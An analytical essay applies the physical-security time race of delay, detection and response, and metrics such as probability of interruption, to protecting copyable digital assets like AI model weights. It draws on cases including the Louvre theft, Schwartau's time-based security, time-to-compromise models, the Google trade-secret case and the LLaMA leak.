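# Delay, detection and response when the asset can be copied: from vaults to AI model weights

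## How delay, detection and response protect a physical object

Physical protection is the branch of security engineering that deals with the theft and sabotage of objects such as nuclear material, weapons and museum pieces. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) assumes that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier. A wall or a safe delays the intruder, which helps only if someone who can stop the intruder is already on the way. A protection system therefore has to detect intruders, delay them and send a response. This reasoning suits objects that a thief must carry away. It is much less clear how far it applies to information, which a thief can take by copying. The question matters to companies that build AI models because their most valuable property is a set of files.

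To stop an intruder, guards must arrive after the first alarm but before the intruder finishes. The US military design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* calls this a "time race". Barriers have one role in it, which is to delay the intruder after the sensor has triggered.

The theft of French crown jewels from the Louvre on 19 October 2025 was a close race between the thieves and the police. The thieves drove a furniture lift up to the museum, climbed onto a balcony and cut through a window, which set off an alarm. *Museum Security Community Reckons with Louvre Theft Aftermath*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the raid lasted nine minutes, four of them inside the gallery, and that museum staff called the police about five minutes after it began. The police first went to the wrong location, as Newsday (2025) reported from a French Senate hearing,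 and the thieves escaped with roughly 30 seconds to spare. Either a faster call to the police or display cases that resisted a cutting tool for half a minute longer would probably have changed the result.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces inside an AI model, are very different from physical valuables. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the learned parameters of trained models. The Decoder reported that V4-Pro, a model published by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 4o4-ai puts its files at 865 gigabytes, which would fit on a single consumer hard drive. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone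 who already holds the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers slot into), and RAND notes that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. A copy works as well as the original because it consists of exactly the same numbers. For example, 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page describes a mirror of a compressed version of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash as "byte-for-byte" identical to the original publisher's, so the model will work the same way from either source. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall copies of weights they have released on purpose, and the same is true of stolen weights.

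### Timely detection

The IAEA treats detection as complete only when somebody has assessed the alarm and found it genuine. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, Rodriguez and Snell, 2007), teaching material for an international course run by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, accordingly calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probabilities that the sensor senses the intruder, that its signal reaches the people who evaluate alarms, and that they judge it correctly. If each stage has a 90% chance of working, the chance of detection is about 73%. At the Louvre, a camera inside the gallery was picking up the spot where the men were cutting, but this did not count as detection because nobody was watching the live feed, as reported in *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier* (Burridge and Shalvey, 2025).

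Response time runs from the sensor's signal until enough guards are in the right place to stop the intruder. It includes assessing the alarm, alerting the guards, collecting weapons, starting vehicles, travelling and deploying. Matter, Rodriguez and Snell recommend that analysts enter a time the guards can reliably meet, which is normally longer than their average.

Delay helps guards only after a sensor has detected the intruder. People misjudge delay more often than detection or response, because a thick wall looks secure even when it has no sensor. Suppose a thief drills all night through a vault wall without a sensor, then trips an alarm at an inner door with one minute of work left. The guards have only that minute to respond, because nothing alerted them during the hours of drilling. Matter, Rodriguez and Snell call delay without prior detection "not meaningful", except perhaps as a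 deterrent, which their calculation leaves out. Detection also fails if too little delay follows it. When even an excellent sensor is right beside the target, guards across the site cannot arrive in time.

A site's protection depends on timely detection, meaning detection early enough for the guards to arrive before the intruder finishes. Neither the total delay on a route nor the total chance of an alarm measures this by itself. A site can have ten minutes of barriers and no working sensor, or a near-certain alarm that comes ten seconds before the intruder finishes. To find which sensors are early enough, an analyst starts at the end of the intruder's route and adds up the delays backwards until they exceed the response time. The last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time is the critical detection point. Any later alarm comes too late for them to stop the intruder.

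The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that the system detects the intruder at or before the critical detection point. If K sensors qualify, and the chances that they detect the intruder are P_1, P_2 and so on up to P_K, then

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_1) × (1 − P_2) × … × (1 − P_K)

Each bracket is the chance that a thief slips past one sensor. Their product is the chance of slipping past all of them, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one sensor works in time. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the sensors fail independently. If a thief can disable every sensor at once by cutting the power to the alarm system, the formula badly overstates the protection.

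### A vault with three sensors

In a hypothetical building, a fence, a door and a vault each have a sensor, but the way out has none. Each sensor sits at the start of its barrier, so it can trigger before the thief begins work on that barrier. The guards need 180 seconds to respond.

| Step | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 s | 240 s |
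| Door | 0.8 | 60 s | 230 s |
| Vault | 0.9 | 120 s | 170 s |
| Exit | no sensor | 50 s | 50 s |

An alarm at the fence leaves the guards 240 seconds before the thief escapes, and an alarm at the door leaves 230. Both are enough, because the guards need 180 seconds to arrive. An alarm at the vault leaves only 170, so they arrive ten seconds too late. The door is therefore the critical detection point, and the vault sensor doesn't count towards the probability of interruption (P_I), even though it is the best sensor on the site. The thief gets past the fence undetected half the time and past the door one time in five, so P_I = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90.

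If the response time is cut to 160 seconds, the vault alarm comes in time and P_I = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.99. The 20-second cut reduces the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. Making the vault take 20 seconds longer to open would have the same effect without any change to the guards. But P_I would stay at 0.90 even if the fence took an hour to climb, because a thief who had evaded both outer sensors would still reach the vault with 170 seconds to go.

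The sensor's position within each step also matters. If the same sensors were placed so that they triggered only after the thief had got through each barrier, the times left would be 230, 170 and 50 seconds. Only the fence sensor would then count toward P_I, which would drop to 0.50.

The probability of interruption, P_I, changes in jumps because each sensor either detects intruders early enough for guards to stop them or doesn't. Matter, Rodriguez and Snell describe a building where P_I is 0.6 for response times of four, five and six minutes, then zero at seven. A manager who saw only the first three results could think that slower guards made no difference. In their main example, where saboteurs are trying to destroy a pump, P_I rises from 0.64 to 0.9973 after three changes: guards respond in 40 seconds instead of 120, the outer door gets a better sensor, and the work at the pump takes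 30 seconds longer. They add that the site probably does not need all three.

### Stopping the intruder

Arriving in time is only half of the guards' job. The probability of neutralization, P_N, is the chance that guards who do arrive in time defeat the intruder, whether by killing, capturing or putting the intruder to flight. System effectiveness is the product of the two:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If the guards in the vault example win nine encounters out of ten, then P_E = 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81, and about one attempt in five succeeds. With the faster response, P_E rises to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The chance of failing to interrupt the attacker in time falls tenfold, but most of the remaining failures are encounters that the guards lose, which extra sensors would not prevent.

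Security analysts estimate P_N from expert judgement, mathematical models, computer simulations, records of real attacks and staged battles in which one team plays the intruders. None of these methods is very precise. Staged battles are hard to run in large numbers, and the IAEA cautions that an estimate from a small sample is less reliable.

Multiplying P_I by P_N is correct by definition, because P_N is the chance of winning given an interruption. A more basic problem arises when an analyst takes P_I from one model and P_N from a separate, cruder one and multiplies them, a shortcut that the Sandia course uses in class while labelling it "now-discredited". How a fight goes depends on when the alarm came, how many guards had arrived by then and where the intruders were standing. Analysts commonly address this by simulating the fight from the critical detection point onwards, but that point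 usually lies close to the target, and the IAEA regards it as often unrealistic that nobody would have noticed the intruders sooner. Current US practice, as Matter, Rodriguez and Snell describe it, is to write a detailed attack scenario and estimate P_E for that scenario as a whole. The 0.81 above is best read as an illustration of how the parts fit together, not as a forecast of how often a real site would win.

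### The weakest path

The analysis so far covers one route, but real sites have many, and the number grows quickly. In the IAEA's small illustration, two ways through the perimeter and four ways into the building give eight routes. An analyst calculates P_I for each route and takes the lowest as the result for the whole site, on the assumption that the intruder will find that route. Averaging would be wrong because intruders don't choose routes at random. In the pump example, saboteurs who use a stolen credential at the outer door instead of force get through faster but are more likely to be detected, and P_I is 0.91. The result for the site remains 0.64, the P_I for forced entry, as long as saboteurs can still force the door.

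Ozkutuk and Chirayath, in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated attacks on a hypothetical nuclear institute whose guards needed 700 seconds to respond. They ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of intruder strategy and inside help. The average P_I was 0.86 for intruders who picked a path at random and 0.83 for those who knew the layout and headed for the most vulnerable path. That gap is small compared with the spread in the results, which suggests the site's protection was fairly even to start with. Inside help had a larger effect, lowering P_I to 0.73 when an insider removed both detection and delay at a point on the most vulnerable path.

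The same study compared P_I with the cost of the sensors and found no linear relationship. A design costing about $19,000 could reach 0.98, while one costing $28,000 could reach only 0.6. The costs are rough, since they are suppliers' list prices multiplied by five to allow for nuclear-grade equipment, but the pattern is what one would expect from the weakest-path rule, because money spent on a route the intruder will not take adds nothing. Newsday reported that, according to the Senate inquiry, the balcony used by the Louvre thieves had been identified as a weak point years earlier, and the museum had never reinforced it.

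### The way in and the way out

A saboteur only has to reach the target, but a thief also has to leave with it, so for theft the analyst counts the route in both directions. This makes the analysis larger (if any way in can be combined with any way out, eight routes become 64), but the thief's need to leave gives the guards a second chance to stop the theft.

The vault example shows how much that chance can matter. The exit has no sensor, but running and climbing out takes the intruder 50 seconds. If the intruder instead wants to destroy the object, and can do so as soon as the vault opens, the guards lose those 50 seconds. The times left at the fence, door and vault become 190, 180 and 120 seconds. The guards need 180 seconds and must be faster than the intruder, so an alarm at the door is no longer early enough and only the fence sensor counts. P_I falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

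Designers can also add delay to the thief's way out. In one classroom exercise in the Sandia course, a thief steals reactor fuel in twelve steps, five of them after taking the fuel. The thief leaves through an emergency exit, crosses the grounds, climbs one fence, crosses the zone between the fences and climbs the other. Students then calculate the effect of locking that emergency exit and controlling it from the alarm station. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training module, *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, students count backwards from the outer fence. Climbing it takes 10 seconds, crossing to it 30, getting out through the emergency exit 10, and freeing the object from its tie-downs 60. The total is 110 seconds and the response takes 100, so an alarm as the thief starts on the tie-downs is just in time.

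A second Oak Ridge example applies the same idea to five armed attackers. They need 155 seconds to get in, take two containers of highly enriched uranium and get out, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. The only sensor early enough to help is on the fence, and the attackers bridge over the fence with a ladder. The module rates the system's effectiveness as very low. It then adds cameras, a second hardened door that takes 25 seconds to breach, and restraints on the containers that take 60 seconds to cut. The attack now lasts 240 seconds, an alarm at the building entrance leaves the guards 160 seconds instead of 100, and the rating rises to very high. Most of the added delay comes from the restraints, which the attackers reach after passing every sensor on the way in, so it gives the guards more time whichever of those sensors raises the alarm.

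Some sites set the stricter goal of stopping the thief before the object leaves its place. Only delays on the way in count toward that goal, but the exit still gives guards extra time to respond if leaving takes effort. On a computer network, the nearest equivalent of a slow exit is a limit on outbound data.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The formulas are short partly because they omit several facts about physical objects. One is that an object can be in only one place. A thief who takes the jewels leaves an empty case, so the owner knows about the loss, and guards who catch the thief at the outer fence get everything back. Even a completed theft can in principle be reversed. By December 2025 the French police had arrested all four suspected members of the Louvre gang but had not recovered the jewels. Finding those particular stones and settings would still undo much of the loss.

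Thieves also have to do the work of breaking in on site. Tim Carpenter, a former head of the FBI's art crime unit, told ASIS International that the Louvre thieves had clearly done their homework. Planning helps thieves pick the weakest route and bring the right tools, but they still can't cut the glass in advance. The slow part of the job takes place at the barrier, after the sensor has had a chance to detect them, which is why an engineer can test a door and record how many seconds it delays an intruder.

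Physical protection also depends on the intruder being there in person, because neutralization means that guards kill, capture or chase off the intruder. Being there puts the intruder at risk too, which deters some people from attacking. This deterrence is part of a site's protection, but the calculation does not include it.

P_E applies to a single attempt, so a value such as 0.81 is tolerable only if attempts are rare. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.81^10, or about 88%. Museums and nuclear sites seldom face that many attempts. Bob Combs, who works on security at the J. Paul Getty Trust, told ASIS International that a security officer could work at an institution for years without facing a theft. Capturing thieves helps keep attempts rare because they cannot try again while in prison.

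Finally, the formulas treat the object's value as fixed. This is reasonable for gold, gemstones or uranium, because their price or danger changes little in the minutes a theft takes. The formulas therefore count any theft as a complete loss, however long it took, and count delay as worthless unless it lets the guards arrive in time. If an asset stopped being useful before a thief could finish stealing it, delay alone could defeat the thief.

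## Earlier attempts to apply the time race to computers

Computer security specialists took up the time race in the late 1990s. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, published it as a set of formulas in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and several groups of researchers have since tried to estimate the values in them. Writing a formula to compare the attacker's time with the defender's on a network was easy, but measuring delay was much harder, because nobody can test a firewall the way an engineer tests a door and record how many seconds it holds.

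### Schwartau's time-based security

Schwartau works with three times. Protection time, P, is how long a barrier holds once an attack has begun. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to notice, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to stop the attack. Schwartau calls an environment secure if

P > D + R

This is equivalent to the physical rule. Subtracting D from both sides shows that P − D, the delay remaining after the alarm, must exceed the response time. Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine for legal technology staff, still explains the formula with the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who then take five minutes to arrive. The bank therefore needs more than seven minutes of protection.

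In Schwartau's main example, robbers smash the window of a jewelry store. The glass breaks at once, so P = 0, and the sensors detect the break within a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who spend 20 seconds checking the call and another 20 sending a car. The drive takes one to four minutes. Careful robbers plan for the shortest drive, which makes R 120 seconds and D + R 121 seconds. Schwartau uses the same figure for the store's risk, but a careful owner would plan for the longest drive, which makes D + R 301 seconds.

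If P is zero, the inequality can never hold, so asking whether the store is secure is pointless. Schwartau asks instead how much the robbers can take before the police arrive. He calls the time available to them exposure time:

E = D + R

He recommends the same assumption for computer networks. A bank vault comes with a measured time for resisting a given cutting torch, but no vendor guarantees how long a firewall will hold. New flaws appear daily, and staff misconfigure security products or forget to switch them back on after maintenance. A test shows only the network's state at the time of testing. *The Speed of Security* (Schneier, 2003) gives a supporting example. For six months, the flaw behind the Slammer worm was one of hundreds that administrators knew about, and many of them ignored the patch. On 25 January 2003 someone released the worm, and the protection time of an unpatched server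 fell to almost nothing that morning, although the server itself had not changed.

Setting P to zero is a cautious assumption, not an estimate. Firewalls stop many attackers, and a manager who sets P to zero cannot compare two firewalls or decide what a better one is worth. Schwartau advises measuring detection and reaction first and choosing protective products only afterwards. His book *Time Based Security* has a chapter called "Do You Really Need Any Protection?"

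A company can measure how quickly it detects and responds to an attack. In Schwartau's network example, a detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds, notifying the staff takes two minutes, the right person needs five minutes to get somewhere they can act, and the fix takes two more, for a total exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning. Even nine minutes would have been too slow against Slammer, which Schneier says infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

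Schwartau considers reaction the most neglected part of computer security. He wants managers to agree in advance which reactions to allow for each alarm, because he has seen companies almost come to a halt during an attack for lack of such a policy.

His treatment of detection is weaker. The system in his example can detect "any known attack" in 10 seconds, which leaves D undefined for an attack nobody has seen before. Physical security analysts estimate each sensor's chance of detecting an attack and combine the chances into P_I, but the exposure time calculation has no equivalent step. If a network's sensors detect half of all attacks, exposure time is nine minutes for that half and unlimited for the rest, so a single value of E cannot describe both.

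Schwartau leaves each company to work out its own loss. He mentions a method for identifying which files are vulnerable but does not describe it in his article. For theft by copying, one simple ceiling is exposure time multiplied by the speed of the connection:

largest possible loss = E × transfer rate

At one gigabit per second, a thief with 9 minutes and 10 seconds could copy about 69 gigabytes, or 8% of DeepSeek's 865-gigabyte V4-Pro. At ten gigabits per second, the thief could copy about four-fifths of the model, and at a hundred, the thief could copy all of it in 69 seconds. This limit on how much a thief can copy does not protect passwords or encryption keys, which take a fraction of a second to copy at any of these speeds. It is more promising for large files, because the defender can choose the transfer rate.

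### Routes that cross between the building and the network

Schwartau's basic formula covers one barrier and one alarm, but most sites have many of both, some of which depend on computers. Depoy, Phelan and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Risk assessment for physical and cyber attacks on critical infrastructures* that assessors who study physical and computer security separately cannot properly model an attack in which hackers turn off the alarms before a forced entry.

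In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues describe PACRAT, the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool, which looks for such routes. They built it at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. An analyst enters the site's rooms and network zones as "areas", then the paths between them. Paths have a direction, because leaving a building or sending data out of a network may involve different controls from getting in. Each path has safeguards, each with a chance of detection and a delay. A locked office door, for example, might have a 40% chance of detection and a delay of three minutes.

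The analyst also enters what an attacker can do after reaching each area, so an attack on a computer can change the physical part of the model. For example, an attacker who gets into the access-control server can open every password-controlled lock on the site.

PACRAT then simulates the attack many times. The attacker moves stealthily until a safeguard detects the intrusion, then takes the fastest option available. The defender wins if the attacker has not finished by the end of the response time, which starts at the first detection. The analyst can see which paths successful attackers used most often. The analyst can also represent an insider by starting the attacker partway in.

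The vault described earlier shows how much a mixed route can matter. A thief who attacked it on foot faced a P_I of 0.90. If the thief first breaks into the access-control server, unlocks the door and switches off its sensor, the 60 seconds of work at the door disappear. An alarm at the fence now leaves the guards 180 seconds, and they need all 180 to get there, so they arrive too late. P_I drops to zero unless somebody notices the attack on the server and warns the guards in time. If the chance of that is 0.25, P_I for this route is 0.25, and the weakest-path rule makes it the result for the whole site. Someone who assessed only the building would still report 0.90, while an assessment of the network alone might record a break-in at a server that held nothing worth stealing.

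MacDonald and colleagues first modelled an electrical substation, in which the attacker tried to open a switch by hand or through a computer. In later models the attacker had to enter a facility, take an object and leave with it. MacDonald and colleagues call the results promising but report few of them. The most specific result is that one system was much more secure than its operators believed, because its alarms and access control were separate. The researchers do not compare PACRAT's predictions with real or staged attacks. Neither of the targets they describe was data, although the tool allows data as a target.

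MacDonald and colleagues' figures for computer safeguards are placeholders, which they label "notional". They say testers have measured physical safeguards, but comparable data for computer ones are not widely available. A firewall on a single machine, two-factor authentication and software that controls which devices may join the network all have the same values: a 25% chance of detection, a delay of 6 against an attacker in a hurry and a delay of 3 against a stealthy one. The two delays also seem to be reversed, since an attacker in a hurry should be faster.

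PACRAT still reached the market. PNNL's *DHS S&T announces new cybersecurity risk analysis tool on the commercial market* (2016) reported that RhinoCorps, a small company that makes assessment software, had licensed it. The tool can be useful without good delay figures, because a map of which computers control which doors shows some weak routes. But an analyst needs those figures to work out whether the guards will arrive in time.

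### Simulated attackers

Fred Cohen, a computer scientist known for early research on viruses, ran millions of simulated attacks for *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences* (1999), varying the type of attacker, the strength of the defender and the time the defender took to detect and react. *Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System* (Papadaki, Furnell and colleagues, 2003) reports his best-known results. A skilled attacker succeeded 80% of the time if ten hours passed between detection and response, and 95% of the time if 20 hours passed. At 30 hours the attacker always succeeded, however good the administrator. If a skilled administrator responded instantly, the attacker almost never succeeded.

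These percentages imply an estimate of delay. If a response always ends the attack, the share of attackers who succeed against a ten-hour response is the share who need less than ten hours to finish after detection. The three figures are close to the 80%, 96% and 99% that would result if attackers had an 80% chance of finishing in every ten-hour period. On that pattern, half would finish within about four hours and twenty minutes after detection.

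The results then depend on how fast the simulated attacker is. With the nine-minute reaction time from Schwartau's network example, and on the same pattern, about 2% of attackers would finish before the defender stopped them. If attackers worked ten times faster, 21% would, and if they worked a hundred times faster, 91% would. A defender who trusted the original figures could feel safe with a response that would fail against most attackers working a hundred times faster.

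Cohen's percentages are counts of simulated attacks, and his abstract mentions only a brief discussion of validation. Other researchers have nevertheless repeated them as facts about real attackers. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) cites them nearly twenty years later but omits the condition that the administrator be skilled, so it gives the attacker practically no chance against any immediate response. Papadaki and colleagues used the figures to argue for automated response, which is a reasonable conclusion even if the numbers are wrong. They also explained that administrators distrust automated response because a false alarm can make the software cut off legitimate users. Their prototype therefore chooses milder responses when an attack is less certain.

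Later simulations have a firmer basis but still do not show how long a barrier delays an attacker. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) presents a statistical model of intruders and defenders, validated with real-world data. It finds that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting. This finding compares two skills and gives little indication of how many minutes a particular barrier adds. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes three attackers of different skill who run reconnaissance commands and exploits on a digital twin, a working virtual copy of a network. The commands are realistic, but each attacker follows a script and takes one action per time step, so the researchers chose the pace of the attack.

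### Time to compromise

A team at Idaho National Laboratory tried to estimate delay directly. It had to judge how much a round of security improvements had helped CS60, a small industrial control system. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, defined time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a given machine. They distinguished three situations:

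- The attacker already has an exploit (a working method of attack) for one of the machine's known flaws. This takes one working day on average.
- The machine has known flaws, but the attacker must find or write an exploit. Each attempt takes 5.8 days.
- The attacker can use none of the known flaws and has to wait for a new one. This takes an expert 21 days and a novice 193.

The expected time T is the average of the three, weighted by how likely each situation is:

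T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times for the three situations, P₁ is the chance that the attacker has an exploit ready, and u is the chance that none of the known flaws is usable. The model sets P₁ = 1 − e^(−Vm/k), where V is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of flaws in a public database, 9,447 at the time. The weakest machine in CS60 had 19 flaws. An expert with 450 exploits would have one ready about 60% of the time and could always write one when none was ready, so T = 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

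| Attacker | Exploits to hand | Share of flaws usable | Original system | Improved system | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

The results are given to more decimal places than the inputs justify. The 5.8 days came from a 2004 report by the security company Symantec on how soon exploit code followed the announcement of a flaw. McQueen and colleagues chose the eight-hour working day "somewhat arbitrarily", based on an experiment in which pairs of amateur attackers needed about four hours and a remark by Cohen that preparing a serious attack takes a few days. They took the novice's 50 exploits from the number on a public website and assumed larger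 numbers for better attackers. The shares of usable flaws came from one expert's judgement of 20 examples.

The comparison between the two versions of CS60 is more believable than the day counts, because some of the errors affect both versions equally. Scans for serious flaws found 154 before the improvements and 21 afterwards, a fall of 86%. But most of the repairs were on machines the attacker did not need to use. The weakest machine still had 11 of its 19 flaws, and the estimated time to compromise it rose by only 15% to 43%, depending on the attacker. (McQueen and colleagues give 13% to 30%, apparently because they divided the increase by the new time instead of the old one.)

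In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006), the same team combined these times into complete attack routes. The shortest route for an expert who wanted to control CS60's field equipment took 5.9 days: one for reconnaissance, 2.9 to break into the weakest machine and two to learn to misuse it. The team then assumed that risk is inversely proportional to this time, so doubling the time would halve the risk. That assumption conflicts with the time race, because adding a day to the route would make a large difference to a defender who needs six days to react but none to one who needs an hour or a month.

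McQueen and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had not validated their estimates, and that one of their assumptions, that exploits are spread evenly across flaws, was incorrect. They planned experiments to measure the missing quantities, but their January 2006 paper reported that the data they needed were still unavailable. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised their measure to address mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

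Schwartau's inequality needs the delay after detection, which even an accurate time to compromise would not measure. About four-fifths of the expert's 2.9 days goes to finding or writing an exploit, and an attacker can do much of that work on a private computer, where the defender's sensors can't detect it. Like the night of drilling through a vault wall that has no sensor, this undetected work gives the defender no time to respond, and the model does not separate it from the time after detection.

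## What changes when theft leaves the original in place

The time race suits objects that can be in only one place. A thief who copies a file leaves the original with its owner, so although the race may run much as it did for the vault, losing it has different consequences. The owner sees nothing missing, recovering one copy does not end the loss, and the thief never needs to break in again.

### Nothing goes missing

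Museums and nuclear sites count their stock. A count comes too late to stop a thief, but it limits how long a theft can go unnoticed. If the owner of the vault described earlier checks its contents every seven days, a theft that got past every sensor goes unnoticed for at most a week, and for three and a half days on average.

Counting files does not reveal that one has been copied, because the originals are all still there. Software can detect changes to a file by comparing it with a fingerprint calculated earlier, but copying a file does not change it. The owner has to catch the copying as it happens or find a record of it afterwards.

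Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They were not model weights, but they were just as easy to copy.

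Google had software to detect such transfers, but a security employee testified that Ding's method removed details the software relied on, such as authors' identifiers and the folder a document came from, The Wire China reported from the trial. The uploads were still in Google's logs, among about six million upload and download events a day. Nobody connected them to a theft until late December 2023, when an outsider told Google that Ding had presented a startup in Beijing. Google cut off his access about an hour later, but by then 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight months since the main series ended.

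Investigators then used Google's logs to reconstruct what Ding had taken, which is part of what a stock count does. A stock count can also reveal a theft that nobody suspected, but investigators searched these logs only after a tip gave them a name.

Even an owner who knows about a break-in may need weeks to learn what the thieves copied. Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider on 24 October 2026. Notion, a workplace software company and Fireworks customer, published a timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that they might have accessed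 customer data. On 8 November, 15 days after the attackers got in, it confirmed the final list of accessed data, which included transcripts of customers' chats.

### Getting one copy back

Google nearly uncovered Ding's copying three weeks before the tip. It noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December. Ding signed a statement saying he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from his job. The investigator closed the case. In January the FBI found the earlier files, more than 1,000 of them, still in his account. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed the statement.

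Ding also deleted thousands of PDF files from his work laptop after Google suspended his access, but the copies in his account remained.

The FBI seized his devices and searched his accounts, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. This is reassuring, but less so than recovering a stolen jewel, because police who seize a thief's laptop cannot rule out another copy of the files on a drive they don't know about.

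Victims of extortion have the same problem when they pay thieves to delete data. PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores school records, paid after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that appeared to show the thieves deleting the files. In May 2025 someone used data from that breach to demand money from individual school districts. Victims can't check whether a gang has kept its promise, though it has some reason to, since victims will stop paying a gang known for breaking promises. When Britain's National Crime Agency seized the ransomware gang LockBit's systems in 2024, it found data from victims who had already paid.

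Deleting the owner's copy does not help either. Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November, 11 days after the attackers had reached the machines, but still told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat. Replacing a password makes the stolen one useless because systems no longer accept it. The owner of stolen model weights has no similar remedy, because the weights run on the thief's own computers.

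### One success is enough

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass it on to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating. The image model of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, had leaked in a similar way in October 2022, after a break-in. In both cases the weights reached a much larger group of people without a second theft.

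The loss may eventually stop mattering, because a stolen model becomes outdated. Until then, the company has to prevent every theft. If the chance of a leak is 5% each year, the chance that the weights are still secret after ten years is about 60% (0.95^10).

Companies add to this risk by making copies themselves, because they need the weights on many servers to answer users. Suppose an owner divides a jewel collection equally among 20 vaults, and each has a 1% chance of being emptied in a given year. On average the owner loses 1% of the collection a year. If 20 data centres each hold a full set of weights, and each independently has the same 1% chance of a theft, the chance that a thief gets the whole model within a year is

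1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If a company keeps copies at 20 sites, each with an independent 1% annual risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen within five years is 63%. To reduce that to 5%, the company would have to cut each site's annual risk to about 0.05%. A weakness shared by all the sites, such as one administrator account that works everywhere, would change these figures, but it would also let one thief steal the same asset from any of the 20 sites.

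### Stolen cryptocurrency can be spent only once

Some digital assets are lost to their owner when stolen. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Ether exists as entries in a public ledger, and the computers that maintain the ledger reject any attempt to spend the same coin twice. The theft therefore left Bybit with an empty wallet, which anybody could see, and the thieves had to move the coins through other people's services to turn them into ordinary money.

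The defenders could act on those movements. The FBI published addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges to block transactions from those addresses. The thieves had also taken a token called cmETH, whose issuer imposed a waiting period on withdrawals. The issuer blocked the withdrawal and recovered tokens worth about $43 million. Like the slow exit from the vault, the waiting period left time to stop the thieves after they had taken the tokens.

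Most of the money stolen from Bybit was not recovered. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April 2025 that investigators could still trace about 69% of the stolen funds, had lost track of 28% and had frozen less than 4%. Even stolen coins are much easier to trace than to recover. But a thief who steals model weights can use them without first exchanging them for anything, so there may be no later transaction to trace or freeze.

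The secret key that controls a cryptocurrency wallet is a small file, and a thief can copy it without the owner noticing. But everyone who holds the key is competing for the same coins, so an owner who discovers the theft in time can move the coins to a new wallet and make the stolen key worthless.

### How the law treats a copy

American courts have had trouble fitting copying into laws about stolen goods. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a man had been convicted of transporting stolen property across state lines because he had shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records. Nobody had stolen the records themselves, but prosecutors argued that they counted as stolen because they infringed copyright. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because someone who infringes a copyright does not "wholly deprive its owner of its use". A federal appeals court drew on that decision in *United States v. Aleynikov*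 (2012), when it overturned the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code. He had taken no physical object, so the same law on stolen goods did not apply.

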